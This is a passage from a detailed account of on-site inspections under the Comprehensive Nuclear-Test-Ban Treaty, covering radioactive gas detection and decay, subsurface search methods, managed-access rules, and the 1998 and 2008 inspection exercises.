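Natural uranium, thorium and potassium raise the readings in many places, as does old fallout, especially caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years. In the Diluted Waters survey, the vehicle's detector found a strong, previously unknown hotspot near a plane crash site, which turned out to be thorium-232. The survey took place 47 years after the test, when caesium-137 was the only fission product the researchers could still identify. They had too few samples to say for certain that it came from Diluted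 Waters and not from another Nevada test. Evidence of a recent explosion would have to include shorter-lived substances, such as iodine-131.

The alternative is to collect soil, water or plants and measure them in the laboratory at the base of operations. The Protocol requires inspectors to analyse samples on site whenever possible. In the laboratory, they can shield a sample from background radiation and measure it for longer, but each sample represents only one small spot, and they have to collect, label, transport and prepare it.

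Burnett, Miley and Milbrath (2016) compared the two methods in *Radionuclide observables during the Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. They used the scenario of the 2014 exercise in Jordan, an imaginary underground explosion of 0.5 to 2 kilotons. From real exercise data and models, they worked out how well each method could detect 17 radioactive substances that occur as particles after a nuclear test. The laboratory measurements were more sensitive, and the researchers judged them the best choice for the period when the exercise, or a real inspection, would take place.

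Kreek (2015) drew a different lesson from the same exercise. He thought that field measurements were about as sensitive as laboratory analysis for many of these substances, and that the exercise had shown the logistical limits of sampling. He suggested using field detectors to measure amounts as well as to search, so that inspectors would know which places were worth sampling. The disagreement over sensitivity has a limited effect on how a team would search. A team would want field readings first in either case, because it cannot sample everywhere, and the draft procedure that Kreek wrote with Wimer also refers difficult ground to the laboratory.

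Both methods need particles at the surface, and a well-contained explosion may leave none there. But particles can also form from escaped gas, because some xenon isotopes decay within seconds or minutes into radioactive caesium or barium. In *The 2014 Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty revisited*, Burnett, Miley and colleagues (2018) applied this to a 0.5-kiloton explosion and found that the particles can be easier to detect than the remaining xenon, depending on when the gas escapes. They therefore recommended interpreting gas and particle samples together.

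### How long xenon and argon last

Radioactive noble gases offer the best chance of showing from the surface that a contained explosion was nuclear. Fission produces xenon-133, but a chemical explosion does not. Argon-37 forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock, so the amount depends on both the kind of rock and the device.

Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.2 days and argon-37 one of about 35 days. The share of a gas that is left after t days is 2^(−t/T), where T is the half-life. If the request for an inspection arrives on the day of the explosion and everyone uses all the time allowed, the treaty's calendar gives these figures:

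| Day | Point in the inspection | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Start of fieldwork | 30% | 84% |
| 29 | Progress report | 2% | 56% |
| 64 | End without an extension | 0.02% | 28% |
| 134 | End with the full extension | 0.000002% | 7% |

The percentages apply to all the gas, most of which may still be deep underground. They also leave out the xenon that decaying iodine produces in the first few days. A week's delay before the request would move the start of fieldwork to day 16, when 12 percent of the xenon and 73 percent of the argon would be left.

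These figures suggest that argon is the more useful gas to measure for most of the inspection. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's 2023 report *Measurement of Argon-37 Background Concentrations in the Atmosphere* cites a prediction that argon-37 would escape into the air at higher concentrations than the xenon isotopes within 100 days of an underground explosion.

Xenon also has more sources that could mislead inspectors. Nuclear reactors and plants that make radioactive isotopes for medicine both release it. Analysts can often tell these sources from an explosion by comparing four forms of xenon, but two of them decay quickly. Xenon-135, with a half-life of about nine hours, would be gone before the team arrived. Xenon-133m, with a half-life of a little over two days, would be down to about 6 percent on day 9 and practically gone by day 29. Later samples would allow only a comparison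 of xenon-133 with the longer-lived xenon-131m.

Even this ratio can change on the way to the surface, because xenon moves through rock more easily than the iodine that produces it, and the two separate. Carrigan and colleagues warn that during the first ten days, analysts who ignore this may mistake an explosion for civilian activity, such as isotope production.

### How the gas reaches the surface

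At first, heat and pressure from the explosion push the gas outward. Later, changes in the weather cause most of its movement. When air pressure falls, gas rises through cracks in the rock, and some of it seeps into small pores along the way. When the pressure rises again, it pushes the gas in the cracks back down, but the gas in the pores stays behind and starts closer to the surface the next time the pressure falls. This "barometric pumping" is much faster than diffusion alone. According to *Predicting multiphase flow and tracer transport for an underground chemical explosive test* (Ortiz, Lucero and colleagues, 2026), barometric pumping controls the seepage of gas weeks to months after an explosion.

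In some places gas could arrive much sooner. In 2012 Carrigan and colleagues pumped air and a harmless tracer gas into the chimney of the 1989 Nevada test for ten days. This raised the pressure by about 40 millibars, which they estimated at only 10 to 20 percent of the push that heat from a real explosion would provide. The tracer still reached the surface directly above the explosion in less than two days. Their model predicted that barometric pumping alone would take months. In their simulations of real explosions at the same site, detectable xenon reached the surface less than two days after a 1-kiloton explosion and about half a day after a 10-kiloton one.

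The rock at this site has deep vertical cracks, so gas may move differently at other sites. *Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures* describes an earlier experiment at two former test sites, where pressure from the cavity tended to push gas sideways along permeable layers, while barometric pumping was better at drawing it up. Jordan, Stauffer and colleagues (2015), in *Radionuclide Gas Transport through Nuclear Explosion-Generated Fracture Networks*, simulated explosions in granite and in tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash. The width of the largest cracks strongly affected when the gas arrived, but in opposite ways in the two rocks. An inspection team without detailed knowledge of the local geology could therefore only roughly guess when the gas would arrive.

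An experiment in Nevada shows how rough such predictions can be, even at a well-studied site. In October 2023, scientists set off nearly 14 tonnes of explosives underground together with a xenon tracer. Ortiz and colleagues had used measurements from before the explosion to predict how the gases would spread. Within about 35 metres, the predictions for most gases were within a factor of ten of the measured values, but at some boreholes further away they were far too low. The predictions for xenon near the cavity were much too high. The match improved when the researchers used pressures recorded during the explosion to recalculate how easily gas could pass through the rock. Zeolites, minerals that hold on to xenon, may explain some of the remaining difference.

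Inspectors can improve their chances by sampling while air pressure is falling. At one station in the 2012 experiment, the tracer appeared when pressure fell, vanished when it rose and came back with the next fall. The level of radon, a natural radioactive gas, was 10 to 15 times higher in the soil gas while the researchers were pumping than afterwards, so an unusually high level may indicate that gas is moving up from below. A sudden drop in radon suggests that ordinary air is leaking in and spoiling the sample.

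Leaks of outside air are a serious risk because the samples are so large. A radioactive xenon sample may need 2,000 litres of gas. If a tenth of the ground's volume is pore space, collecting that much empties the pores of 20 cubic metres of ground, and outside air may flow in to replace the gas.

The sampling methods work when gas is present. In a test described in *Noble Gas Migration Experiment to Support Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Verification* (2015), researchers put radioactive xenon, argon-37 and a chemical tracer into a former explosion cavity in Nevada and later detected all three in soil gas. However, they already knew where to sample, and a real inspection team would have to find that out first. A lack of gas would not prove that the inspected state had not carried out a nuclear test. According to the CTBTO, monitoring stations detected xenon after North Korea's tests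 in 2006 and 2013 but not after its 2009 test.

### Argon that occurs naturally

In 2009 the CTBTO said in its brochure that argon-37 does not occur naturally and would be a clear sign of a nuclear explosion. Riedmann and Purtschert (2011), in *Natural 37Ar Concentrations in Soil Air*, published the first measurements of natural argon-37 in the ground. It forms when neutrons produced by cosmic rays strike calcium in the soil. The highest levels, about 100 millibecquerels per cubic metre (one radioactive decay every ten seconds), were at depths of 1.5 to 2.5 metres, because the gas escapes more easily nearer the surface and fewer neutrons reach deeper soil. Below eight metres the level was under 20 millibecquerels per cubic metre.

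The open air contains far less argon-37, about 1 to 5 millibecquerels per cubic metre, according to *Ar-37 in Atmospheric and Sub-Soil Gases* (2015). Riedmann and Purtschert estimated that some soils could reach 1,000 millibecquerels per cubic metre, especially at high altitude where the ground is rich in calcium and lets little gas through. The level at a single spot also changes with air pressure, wind and moisture. *The variability of Ar-37 concentrations in soil air* (2015) gives a scatter of about 50 percent around the average.

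A reading of 140 millibecquerels where the natural average is 100 would not show that an explosion had occurred, but a reading of several thousand would be hard to explain without one. To interpret a reading between these levels, a team would need samples from similar soil elsewhere in the inspection area, taken at the same depth and in similar weather.

Nuclear power stations interfere less with the detection of argon-37 than with that of xenon. Kirchner and colleagues (2020), in *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become …*, found only one case that could raise argon-37 above its natural level in the air at moderate distances, an accidental restart of a reactor while its degassing system was not working. Argon-37 thus remains a strong indicator, but not unambiguous proof, as the 2009 brochure claimed it was.

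For much older explosions, researchers are studying argon-39, which lasts for centuries. Alexander, Johnson and colleagues (2021) note in *Background concentrations of Argon-39 in shallow soil gas* that an earlier study found it in the ground at a test site decades after the explosion. They collected 16 soil gas samples in the western United States to measure how much occurs naturally. Inspectors who arrived years after an explosion would need such a baseline to tell whether a reading was unusual.

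### From 1,000 square kilometres to a few places

A team has only a few weeks in the field, so it cannot apply every technique everywhere. It has to form leads from quick, broad observations and then test them with slower methods. Wimer and Kreek describe a daily cycle in which the team leader reviews the results so far and selects "regions of interest" for the following days. Specialists then decide how to examine each region, go into the field and report back in time for the next round of planning. Radiation measurements can be used to notice unusual radiation, identify substances that could come from a nuclear test, measure their amounts and compare their ratios.

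Suppose a first flight shows a large quarry, a patch of sunken ground and a new road to a hillside. Seismometers then record a dozen shallow tremors within one kilometre of the hillside, which narrows the most promising ground from 1,000 square kilometres to about three. The team sends a crew to measure gamma radiation at the hillside and starts sampling soil gas along cracks there, while another group examines the sunken ground and finds an old well. The quarry stays on the list until the inspectors can compare the times of its blasts with the time of the event that led to the inspection request.

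A good check looks for something that would be present in one case and absent in the other. If the hillside tremors came from mining, they might follow the mine's working hours, and the soil gas should contain no unusual argon. If they came from a nuclear test, they should become rarer over the following weeks, and argon might appear when air pressure falls. More photographs of the road would not help much, because both a mine and a nuclear test need a road.

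The Protocol also gives the inspected state the right to offer data and explanations about the event, from its own monitoring stations or elsewhere, and the inspectors must take these into account and include them in their report. Accurate blasting records, for example, could save several days. But the state could also use such records to mislead the team, so the inspectors would need to check them against their own measurements.

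A team that sends everyone to the first promising place may miss a site with no visible traces, and aftershocks and xenon elsewhere will fade in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to leave seismometers spread across the area and keep some people searching new ground. By the time of the progress report, the team might have two or three places left, each with some evidence of an explosion and some innocent explanation that the team has not yet ruled out.

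### Searching beneath the surface

During the continuation period, the team can look for the cavity, the chimney and buried equipment. In an active seismic survey, a crew sends waves into the ground and records them with a line of sensors. Loose rubble slows and scatters the waves, and the edge of a cavity may reflect them. Resonance seismometry looks for places where the ground vibrates unusually at certain frequencies, as it can above a cavity or broken rock. Both methods can probe deep underground, but natural caves, old mines and fault zones may produce similar results. Seismic surveys also need many sensors and a lot of work for each square kilometre.

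Gravity mapping relies on gravity being slightly weaker above a cavity, because empty space weighs less than rock. A cavity of 300,000 cubic metres, centred 400 metres down in rock that weighs two tonnes per cubic metre, would weaken gravity at the surface by only about 25 parts in a billion. Raising the instrument by eight centimetres has the same effect, so the crew must measure the height of every point very precisely. They must also correct for nearby hills. Even then, a layer of lighter rock or a valley full of loose sediment could look like a cavity.

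Magnetic mapping finds objects that contain iron, such as the steel lining of a borehole. It can cover a fairly wide area from the air and gives more detail on the ground. Pipelines, fences, scrap metal and some volcanic rocks also disturb the magnetic field. Electrical measurements show how easily current flows through the ground and can reveal metal, cables or soil that somebody has dug up and put back. Wet clay and salty groundwater also conduct well, so the results may differ after heavy rain.

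Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses downward and records their reflections. It gives the sharpest picture of shallow objects, such as a cable trench or the top of a filled-in shaft, but it usually reaches a few metres to a few tens of metres in dry ground and much less in wet clay. It could not detect the cavity of the 1989 Nevada test at a depth of 600 metres. Tree roots, boulders and ordinary pipes also reflect the pulses. Inspectors would use radar on a small plot where another technique had already found something odd.

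None of these methods can show that an explosion was nuclear. They can show that a lead is worth following up with more gas samples, or they can rule it out, for instance by tracing a magnetic signal to an abandoned water pipe.

### Drilling for radioactive samples

Drilling can reach radioactive debris that the other techniques may miss, because most of the debris from a contained explosion stays in or near the cavity. A sample of melted rock with short-lived fission products would be very strong evidence of a recent nuclear test. At an old test site, the laboratory would have to rule out an earlier explosion as the source, because caesium-137 alone could be decades old.

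Each borehole tests only a narrow column of rock. The cavity may be only a few tens of metres across and lie several hundred metres down, so a small error in its estimated position could make the drill miss it. A hole with no radioactive material would not rule out an explosion nearby. Drilling into a chimney can also release radioactive gas into the air, which requires safety measures and could contaminate other gas samples, so the team would have to finish its most sensitive sampling nearby before the drill reached the chimney.

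## What the inspected state may withhold

Every search technique depends on getting people or instruments to the right place, and the inspected state has considerable control over that. The treaty defines "access" as both physical entry and the work the team does once it is there. A state can therefore restrict access by keeping inspectors out, or by letting them in and limiting what their detectors record.

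### Between refusal and unrestricted access

Under Article IV, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied with the treaty. It must let the team move around the inspection area and give inspectors access to establish relevant facts. But it may take the measures it considers necessary to protect its national security and confidential information unrelated to the inspection. It may also take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may not use these rights to conceal a violation.

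Managed access is the set of rules meant to reconcile these demands. The Protocol devotes eleven paragraphs to it without defining the term. *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013), by the CTBTO's legal staff, gives a working definition of managed access as arrangements that protect sensitive installations and unrelated confidential information while still giving inspectors limited access. If the state closes a place completely, it must offer another way to demonstrate compliance.

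A state that refused the whole inspection would be in breach of the treaty, as Tabassi and colleagues note. Once it has admitted an inspection, however, the state makes the final decision on each request for access, "taking into account its obligations". Even the United States, which pressed hardest for quick inspections, wanted this protection. In its analysis of the Protocol, the US government foresees exceptional cases in which it might have to deny inspectors access to certain areas.

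### What the state may shield

The Protocol gives five examples of protective measures. The state may:

- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
- limit radiation measurements to the presence or absence of relevant types and energies of radiation;
- limit sampling and analysis in the same way;
- control entry to buildings;
- declare restricted-access sites.

Limits on measurement could hinder the team more than being denied access to a place. A full gamma spectrum might reveal nuclear material that the state keeps for lawful reasons, so the state has grounds to ask for a detector that reports only whether certain substances are present. But without the amounts, the team cannot calculate the ratios that help distinguish a recent explosion from old fallout or a reactor leak.

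During the initial period, inspectors may not enter buildings, except to pass through one that houses the entrance to a mine, cavern or other excavation. In the continuation period, the team leader may request entry to a particular building, stating the purpose, the number of inspectors and what they will do. The team must credibly show that it needs to go in and could not do the work from outside. The state may still impose restrictions or, in exceptional cases and with reasonable justification, keep the inspectors out.

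Each restricted-access site may cover at most 4 square kilometres, and all such sites together may cover at most 50 square kilometres. They must be at least 20 metres apart, with clear boundaries that the inspectors can reach. The state could close no more than 5 percent of an inspection area of the full 1,000 square kilometres. It could close a quarter of a 200-square-kilometre area, because the 50-square-kilometre limit is the same for smaller inspection areas.

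The limit of 4 square kilometres on each site matters more for the search, because no point inside a site of that size, whatever its shape, can be more than about 1.1 kilometres from the boundary. The team may place equipment up to the boundary and look at all open ground inside. American and Russian specialists who rehearsed an inspection in 1998 assumed that seismometers had to be within 2 kilometres of an explosion to detect its aftershocks reliably. On that assumption, seismometers placed around a closed site could still detect aftershocks from an explosion inside it. Soil gas is harder to collect from outside, because it may come up only through cracks directly above the explosion.

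The state does not have to reveal these sites in advance. It must present a site's boundaries only when the team seeks access to a place that contains it. According to the US analysis, this gives the state extra protection, since the team may never ask. Inspectors could therefore plan a day's work around a valley and learn on arrival that part of it is closed.

The inspected state may provide the camera operator, keep the original photographs, and withhold any picture, or part of one, that shows a sensitive site unrelated to the inspection. It may also limit the altitude, number of passes, hovering time and kinds of measurement on flights over such a site.

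### What the team and the observer may do

A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspection mandate by alternative means. The Protocol does not list these means, but the state might, for example, bring a covered object out to the inspectors, let them measure it through its cover, or take a soil sample while they watch. A dispute about one place must not delay work elsewhere.

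The team decides how the inspection proceeds and may change its plan, though it must consider the state's suggestions. It can ask about anything unclear, and the state must explain, but the Protocol sets no deadline for the answer. The team may communicate with Vienna in code, and its papers and living quarters have the same protection as a diplomat's. Escorts may watch everything the inspectors do, as long as they do not delay the work. The inspectors must return any material that proves irrelevant to their purpose.

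The requesting state's observer is not a member of the inspection team. The inspected state has 12 hours after the Executive Council's approval to accept or reject the person proposed. It should normally accept, and a rejection goes into the inspection report. The team must keep the observer informed of its work and findings. The observer can make recommendations and stay in touch with the requesting state's embassy, but can enter only the places the inspected state allows. Observers have most of the inspectors' diplomatic privileges, except the protection for samples and equipment. According to the US analysis, this exception prevents them from bringing in unauthorized instruments or carrying samples away.

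### Equipment, samples and data

Once the treaty is in force, the first conference of its members must approve a list of inspection equipment. The secretariat certifies that each item is calibrated and attaches a seal. When the inspected state checks the equipment at the point of entry, it may exclude any item that lacks approval or certification or does not conform to the inspection mandate. It must complete these checks within the 36 hours it has to get the team to the inspection area. Even if an instrument passes, the state may later restrict its use near a sensitive installation.

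The state's representatives may be present when the team analyses samples on site. The state may keep a portion of every sample and take duplicates, so that it can repeat the analysis and challenge a result it thinks is wrong. The team may send samples abroad only if it shows that it cannot do the necessary analysis on site. At least two laboratories designated by the organization must examine those samples. The Director-General sends the results to the inspected state for comment before passing them to the Council and all other members.

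Such results are unreliable if someone could have swapped or contaminated the sample. Investigators therefore keep a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each sample and when. The Protocol makes the Director-General responsible for a strict system of collection, transport and storage, but leaves the procedures to an operational manual.

The state can also influence which data reach other governments. When it comments on the draft report, it may identify information it considers unrelated to the inspection and wants to keep inside the secretariat. The Director-General must accept its proposed changes "wherever possible". A state with something to hide could use this rule to argue for removing an awkward measurement, although the Director-General would not have to agree.

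### A military base with a radiation reading at its fence

Suppose a square military base, three kilometres on each side, lies in the middle of the inspection area. On day 12, counted from the Council's receipt of the request, a crew measures raised levels of caesium-137 at the fence. At nine square kilometres, the base is too large to be one restricted-access site. The state could divide it into three strips of about three square kilometres each, but would have to leave 20-metre lanes between them. On a plain reading of the Protocol, inspectors could ask to put instruments in those lanes.

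First, however, the team has to do what it can from outside. It measures gamma radiation along the fence, collects soil and air samples, and sets up seismometers around the base. This may narrow the search considerably. Air and distance weaken gamma rays so quickly that a source half a kilometre inside the fence would hardly show. The caesium is therefore probably close to the fence, and the team can ask to see a small piece of ground there, which the state will find easier to grant than a tour of the base.

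The state might reply that it stores a radioactive source on the base for calibrating instruments. It could offer to remove the source while the inspectors repeat their measurement. If the reading disappears, this may settle the matter within a day or two. If the reading persists, or if the state makes no such offer, the team can argue that only soil and gas samples from inside the base would resolve the question. If the team shows this credibly, the Protocol requires the state to admit some inspectors for specific tasks. The two sides must still negotiate how many go in, by which route, and what the state may cover beforehand.

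Only the dates of the progress report and the continuation come from the treaty's calendar. The others assume a fairly cooperative state:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 | The crew finds caesium at the fence |
| 14 | The team asks for an explanation |
| 16 | The state says that the caesium comes from a calibration source |
| 17 | The team asks to enter, and the state declares its restricted-access sites |
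| 22 | Four inspectors take samples on open ground inside |
| 29 | The team sends its progress report |
| 32 | The continuation period begins, and the team asks to enter a storage building |
| 36 | Inspectors enter the building |

The team reaches the open ground after ten days and the building after 24. Xenon-133 falls to about 27 percent of its initial amount after ten days and 4 percent after 24, while argon-37 falls to 82 percent and then 62 percent. The team could enter the building sooner by sending its progress report early, but a report with few findings might give the Council more reason to stop the inspection.

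No outside body can order the state to grant access. The Council has no vote on individual access requests, and the treaty's general rules on disputes provide for consultation or, if both sides agree, a case before the International Court of Justice. Neither is likely to settle the matter before day 64, when the inspection ends unless it has been extended. If the state refused to the end, the team would record the refusal and any alternatives the state had offered. The Council would then have to decide whether the state was protecting a legitimate secret or concealing the site of a nuclear test.

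### The American-Russian exercise of 1998

The United States and Russia tried out some of these rules in two tabletop exercises, in which players work with maps and prepared data instead of going into the field. The exercises took place from 19 to 24 October 1998 in Snezhinsk, a closed town in the Urals with a nuclear weapons laboratory. In the first, Russia wrote the scenario and played the inspected state, while the Americans were the inspectors. They swapped roles for the second. Each exercise covered at most the first 25 days of an inspection, and two evaluators from each country watched both.

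The Russian scenario began with a magnitude 4.0 event that the inspected state attributed to blasting in an open-cast mine. The American inspectors first focused on mines and a radioactive waste store, none of which was the test site. Most of their early seismic detections were local noise that only one station had picked up. When they looked for tremors that several stations had recorded, they located the explosion to within 400 metres.

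In the American scenario, the inspected state blamed a magnitude 3.6 event on a coal mine accident. The Russian inspectors laid out 30 seismometers in a grid with 4-kilometre spacing and detected aftershocks at once. The grid was too coarse to give precise positions and depths, but they later found the site by tracing argon-37. Both teams succeeded, though the players had agreed to leave out bad weather and most logistical problems, and to let argon reach the surface conveniently early.

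Several rules were ambiguous. The American team wanted to spread the 12 hours of the initial overflight over many days, but the evaluators thought the negotiators had intended a single early flight. The treaty did not make clear whether a team with 20 seismometers and ten spares could use all 30 from the start. The Russian inspectors brought a mobile laboratory that was not on the equipment list, and the Americans let them use it. The players also noticed that if the state supplied only one camera operator, the team could not film and take still photographs at the same time.

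Russia and the United States handled access differently as inspected states. Russia used its full 36 hours to examine the inspectors' equipment and tended to forbid anything the treaty did not expressly allow. The Americans let the Russian team through more quickly, but the fictional owner of a plant making medical isotopes objected to a visit because it might expose commercial secrets. The participants concluded that inspectors needed a procedure for such cases. The Americans learned only after the first exercise that Russia would have declared restricted-access sites and kept them out of certain places.

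The inspectors never had to negotiate their way into a closed site, which limits what the exercise can show about managed access. The evaluators described the play as highly cooperative and suggested more adversarial scenarios in future. They recommended another bilateral exercise of at least four days, because compressing 25 days into two and a half had rushed decisions. They also wanted the overflight and equipment questions settled in Vienna before the treaty entered into force, and eventually wanted realistic field trials involving many countries. Other proposals were to rehearse managed access and the continuation period, and to give the Preparatory Commission the results.

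### The unfinished operational manual

Such questions are for the operational manual, which the Protocol requires for overflights, equipment, training and the analysis of samples. Work on it had already begun when the players met in Snezhinsk. The UN's *On-site inspection operational manual* (1998), dated August, is a 68-page draft of a single chapter. CTBTO's *Model text for the draft OSI Operational Manual* (2008) has 252 pages. A 2009 US diplomatic cable, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, describes talks on seven informal papers with proposed changes to the model text. The topics included equipment and reporting, and Iran had a paper of its own.

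The manual was still a draft at the end of 2025, partly because only the first conference of the treaty's members can approve it, and that conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force. The signatory states also have not finished negotiating the text. CTBTO (2026) reports that they continued to work on it in 2025, while the secretariat kept the version for the Namibia exercise unchanged so that people could train with it. In November, ten experts from eight states made the first systematic comparison between the draft and the secretariat's more detailed working documents.

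The draft manual is already in use. In June 2025, a CTBTO course taught future team leaders to write reports according to the draft's guidelines and covered negotiating with the inspected state. A manual can standardize forms, sampling methods and the steps of a request. It could also give examples of what counts as a "credible" case for entry, a "reasonable" effort or an "exceptional" prohibition. But these words come from the Protocol, which also gives the inspected state the final decision on access, and a manual cannot overrule the Protocol. Even with an agreed manual, the team and the state would still have to argue over whether a particular alternative was good enough.

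### Acceptable to states, useful to violators

Tabassi and colleagues defend the protections as a necessary balance between the needs of an inspection and the security of the inspected state. A government that expects inspectors to roam freely through its bases has a strong reason to stay out of the treaty, or to oppose in the Council any inspection of its friends. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency's model agreement for wider inspections also provide for managed access. Most wrongly accused states will have some secrets unrelated to nuclear testing, and the protections let them clear their names without revealing those secrets.

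The objection is that a guilty state can use the same rights to obstruct an inspection. It can dig the test shaft under a base with a real military purpose. It can then declare a restricted-access site at the last moment, answer questions slowly, and negotiate over each inspector and each cover. None of these steps is an open refusal, and each could look reasonable by itself.

The rules protect some kinds of evidence from such tactics better than others. Aftershocks are hard to hide because the closed sites are small, and a chimney or cavity will outlast any negotiation. But short-lived gas can decay while negotiations continue, and it may be the only evidence near the surface that an explosion was nuclear. Delay could therefore leave the Council with good evidence of an underground explosion but no proof that it was nuclear. A deadline for negotiations over closed sites would remove part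 of the advantage of delay, but the Protocol doesn't set one.

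## The 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan

The first rehearsal of a full inspection took place in August and September 2008, with the fieldwork at Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests between 1949 and 1989. One team had to search, negotiate, run a camp and write reports within the same few weeks. The CTBTO prepared for three years and spent about $6 million. The European Union contributed another 672,000 euros and eight states supplied equipment, according to *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*, a report from the site in the Arms Control Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*.

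### The scenario and the players

The organizers invented two neighbouring states, Arcania and Fiducia, and assumed that the treaty was already in force. In the scenario, the monitoring system recorded an event of magnitude 4.05 at Arcania's former nuclear test site on 22 August. Arcania blamed a shallow earthquake about 20 kilometres from the data centre's calculated location. Fiducia had noticed more military activity near the site and detected caesium-137 a few days after the event, so it requested an inspection. An imaginary Executive Council approved the request on 27 August.

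Wang Jun, a CTBTO official, led the inspection team. It had 49 members, with no more than 40 in the field at any time, according to CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)*. John Walker, a British disarmament expert, led the five people who represented Arcania. Their task was to make the inspection difficult, to expose weaknesses in the procedures. A control team ran the scenario and supplied invented measurements where real ones were impossible. The evaluators, under Paul Stokes, followed the work in the field and at the camp, interviewed the participants and carried out a survey. The evaluation was only partly independent, because CTBTO staff took part in it alongside ten outside experts.

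Rebecca Johnson, who attended for the Acronym Institute, puts the total number of people at 185 in *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania* (2008), including about 50 Kazakhs who provided transport, food, and medical and fire services. Several governments sent observers, including those of China, Iran and Israel. The US government sent none because it had boycotted the work on inspections since 2001, but some independent American experts came as observers and evaluators. In the exercise's scenario, Arcania used its right to reject Fiducia's observer, whom the organizers had named Colonel Ayam Aspay.

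### Why an old test site is hard to search

The inspection area measured 40 by 25 kilometres, or 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows. It contained about 30 boreholes from real underground tests, as well as craters, ruined buildings and radioactive debris. Elsewhere, an inspector might treat any of these as a strong lead, but at Semipalatinsk the team had to work out which traces were new. The scenario made this harder because Arcania admitted to more than 20 old tests.

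Radioactivity from past tests was a particular problem. Nearly two-thirds of the caesium-137 produced by the last Soviet tests remained in 2008, and dust from the old test site might have explained the caesium that Fiducia reported. The contamination also slowed the work. Everyone in the camp wore a dosimeter, crews put on masks when they disturbed soil or plants, and health workers checked people and equipment on their return. Kazakhstan limited inspectors to six hours a day in the field for safety reasons.

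The site also had advantages. Boris Kvok, who headed the CTBTO's inspection division, later told member states that its observable traces of real nuclear explosions had been a main reason for choosing it. Inspectors could try their instruments on these traces, which organizers could not have created for an exercise. The setting was realistic too, since a state that wanted to test in secret might well use an old test site, where it could pass off new traces as old ones.

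### From Almaty to the first progress report

On 1 September Wang presented the inspection mandate to Walker in Almaty, which served as Arcania's capital. Walker accepted it under protest and immediately declared one large no-fly zone and another zone where the helicopter had to stay low. He said, correctly, that the treaty entitled the team to only one overflight, and that further flights needed Arcania's consent. He also announced several restricted areas, citing national security, old contamination and unexploded ammunition.

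The two sides then travelled together by train and road to the base of operations, a tented camp just outside the inspection area, arriving on the evening of 3 September. About 50 tonnes of equipment had been flown to Almaty on 18 August, four days before the fictional event, so the exercise could not test how quickly the CTBTO could ship it in a real case.

Arcania's equipment specialist, Li Hua, found broken seals on one container after another. The inspectors replied that many of the seals had broken inside the host country, but Li insisted on checking the contents. CTBTO also reports differences between the packing lists and the lists the inspectors had handed over. These checks, along with safety briefings, took up the morning of 4 September, when the team had hoped to make its first overflight. In the afternoon, crews took photographs and set up the first seismometers. Heavy rain and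 wind grounded the helicopter for the next two days, though a few crews still drove out and came back soaked.

Once the weather improved, four inspectors and two Arcanians made the first flight with an observer and an evaluator. From the air they could easily see the craters and boreholes of the old tests, which made it harder to notice anything new. When the inspectors asked for further flights with gamma-ray detectors, Arcania agreed after several rounds of talks, even over the no-fly zone, but banned cameras and binoculars. The negotiators also discussed covering the helicopter's windows but dropped the idea, partly because they expected a bumpy ride, according to Johnson, who went along on one of these flights (*Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania*, 2008).

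By 10 September the team had found several radiation hotspots, most of which seemed to come from old tests. It had not detected any aftershocks that would support Arcania's claim of an earthquake. By Ford and Walter's averages, the largest aftershock would have a magnitude of about 2.9 after such an earthquake and about 1.6 after an explosion, so the lack of aftershocks was stronger evidence against an earthquake than against an explosion. But the event of 22 August was fictional, so the instruments had no real aftershocks to record, and only the control team could have supplied any.

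The inspectors eventually placed 28 small groups of seismometers, which Wang said covered 80 to 90 percent of the area. On 10 and 11 September these detected and located several small explosions at the edge of the area. Local people had apparently set them off, and each was equivalent to a few kilograms of dynamite. This was one of the best tests of the exercise, because the signals were real and had not been planned as part of it.

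The team sent its progress report on 12 September. It listed trucks and trailers beside a borehole with no construction under way, a patch of scraped ground, an orange trailer and tent in a remote spot, and a new-looking concrete platform over another borehole. The inspectors had found several of the roughly dozen such clues planted by the organizers, but could not tell whether they were related, and the seismic data had not given them a likely location for the event. They named three priority areas and declined to rule out other areas, which annoyed the Arcanians. The imaginary Council nevertheless let the inspection continue.

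### The dispute over the restricted site

The continuation period began on 14 September. The next day Arcania opened an area it had kept closed since the start, saying it had finished clearing unexploded ammunition there. At the same time it declared a restricted-access site of two by two kilometres inside that area, the largest size the treaty permits. Walker also limited where the inspectors could go outside the site and which routes they could use to approach it.

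Wang accepted the restricted site but not the additional limits, which he said broke the treaty. "Take it or leave it!" Walker answered, citing orders from Arcania's defence department. Wang announced that the inspectors would pack up the next day. After a teleconference that evening with the person playing the Director-General, Wang met Walker in private and proposed a flight over the site with gamma-ray detectors, and Walker agreed.

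Wang had the stronger case under the Protocol, which lets inspectors work right up to the boundary of a restricted site, but he still had to accept less than he had asked for. A gamma flight could detect radioactivity on the surface, but it could not replace soil gas samples or a close look at a borehole. The compromise kept the inspection going but left the main question about the site open. The two leaders also reached it unusually quickly. In a real inspection, they might both have had to wait days for instructions from their superiors.

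The team now used magnetic sensors, ground-penetrating radar and electrical methods, along with the techniques from the initial period. It also sampled argon-37 in soil gas for the first time in a CTBTO field exercise. Crews drilled holes one metre deep, pumped the gas into large plastic bags and took the bags to a mobile detector that China had donated. By 14 September, 23 days after the supposed explosion, about 5 percent of any xenon-133 would have been left, compared with 63 percent of any argon-37, though a complete team would still have looked for both.

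### What Arcania was hiding

On 21 September, the second-to-last day of inspection activities, Walker finally took Wang to see the orange trailer and tent inside the restricted site. He kept Wang at a distance and refused to let him take a sample, but collected some soil himself and handed it over. The sample would have had little value as evidence because the inspected state had chosen the spot.

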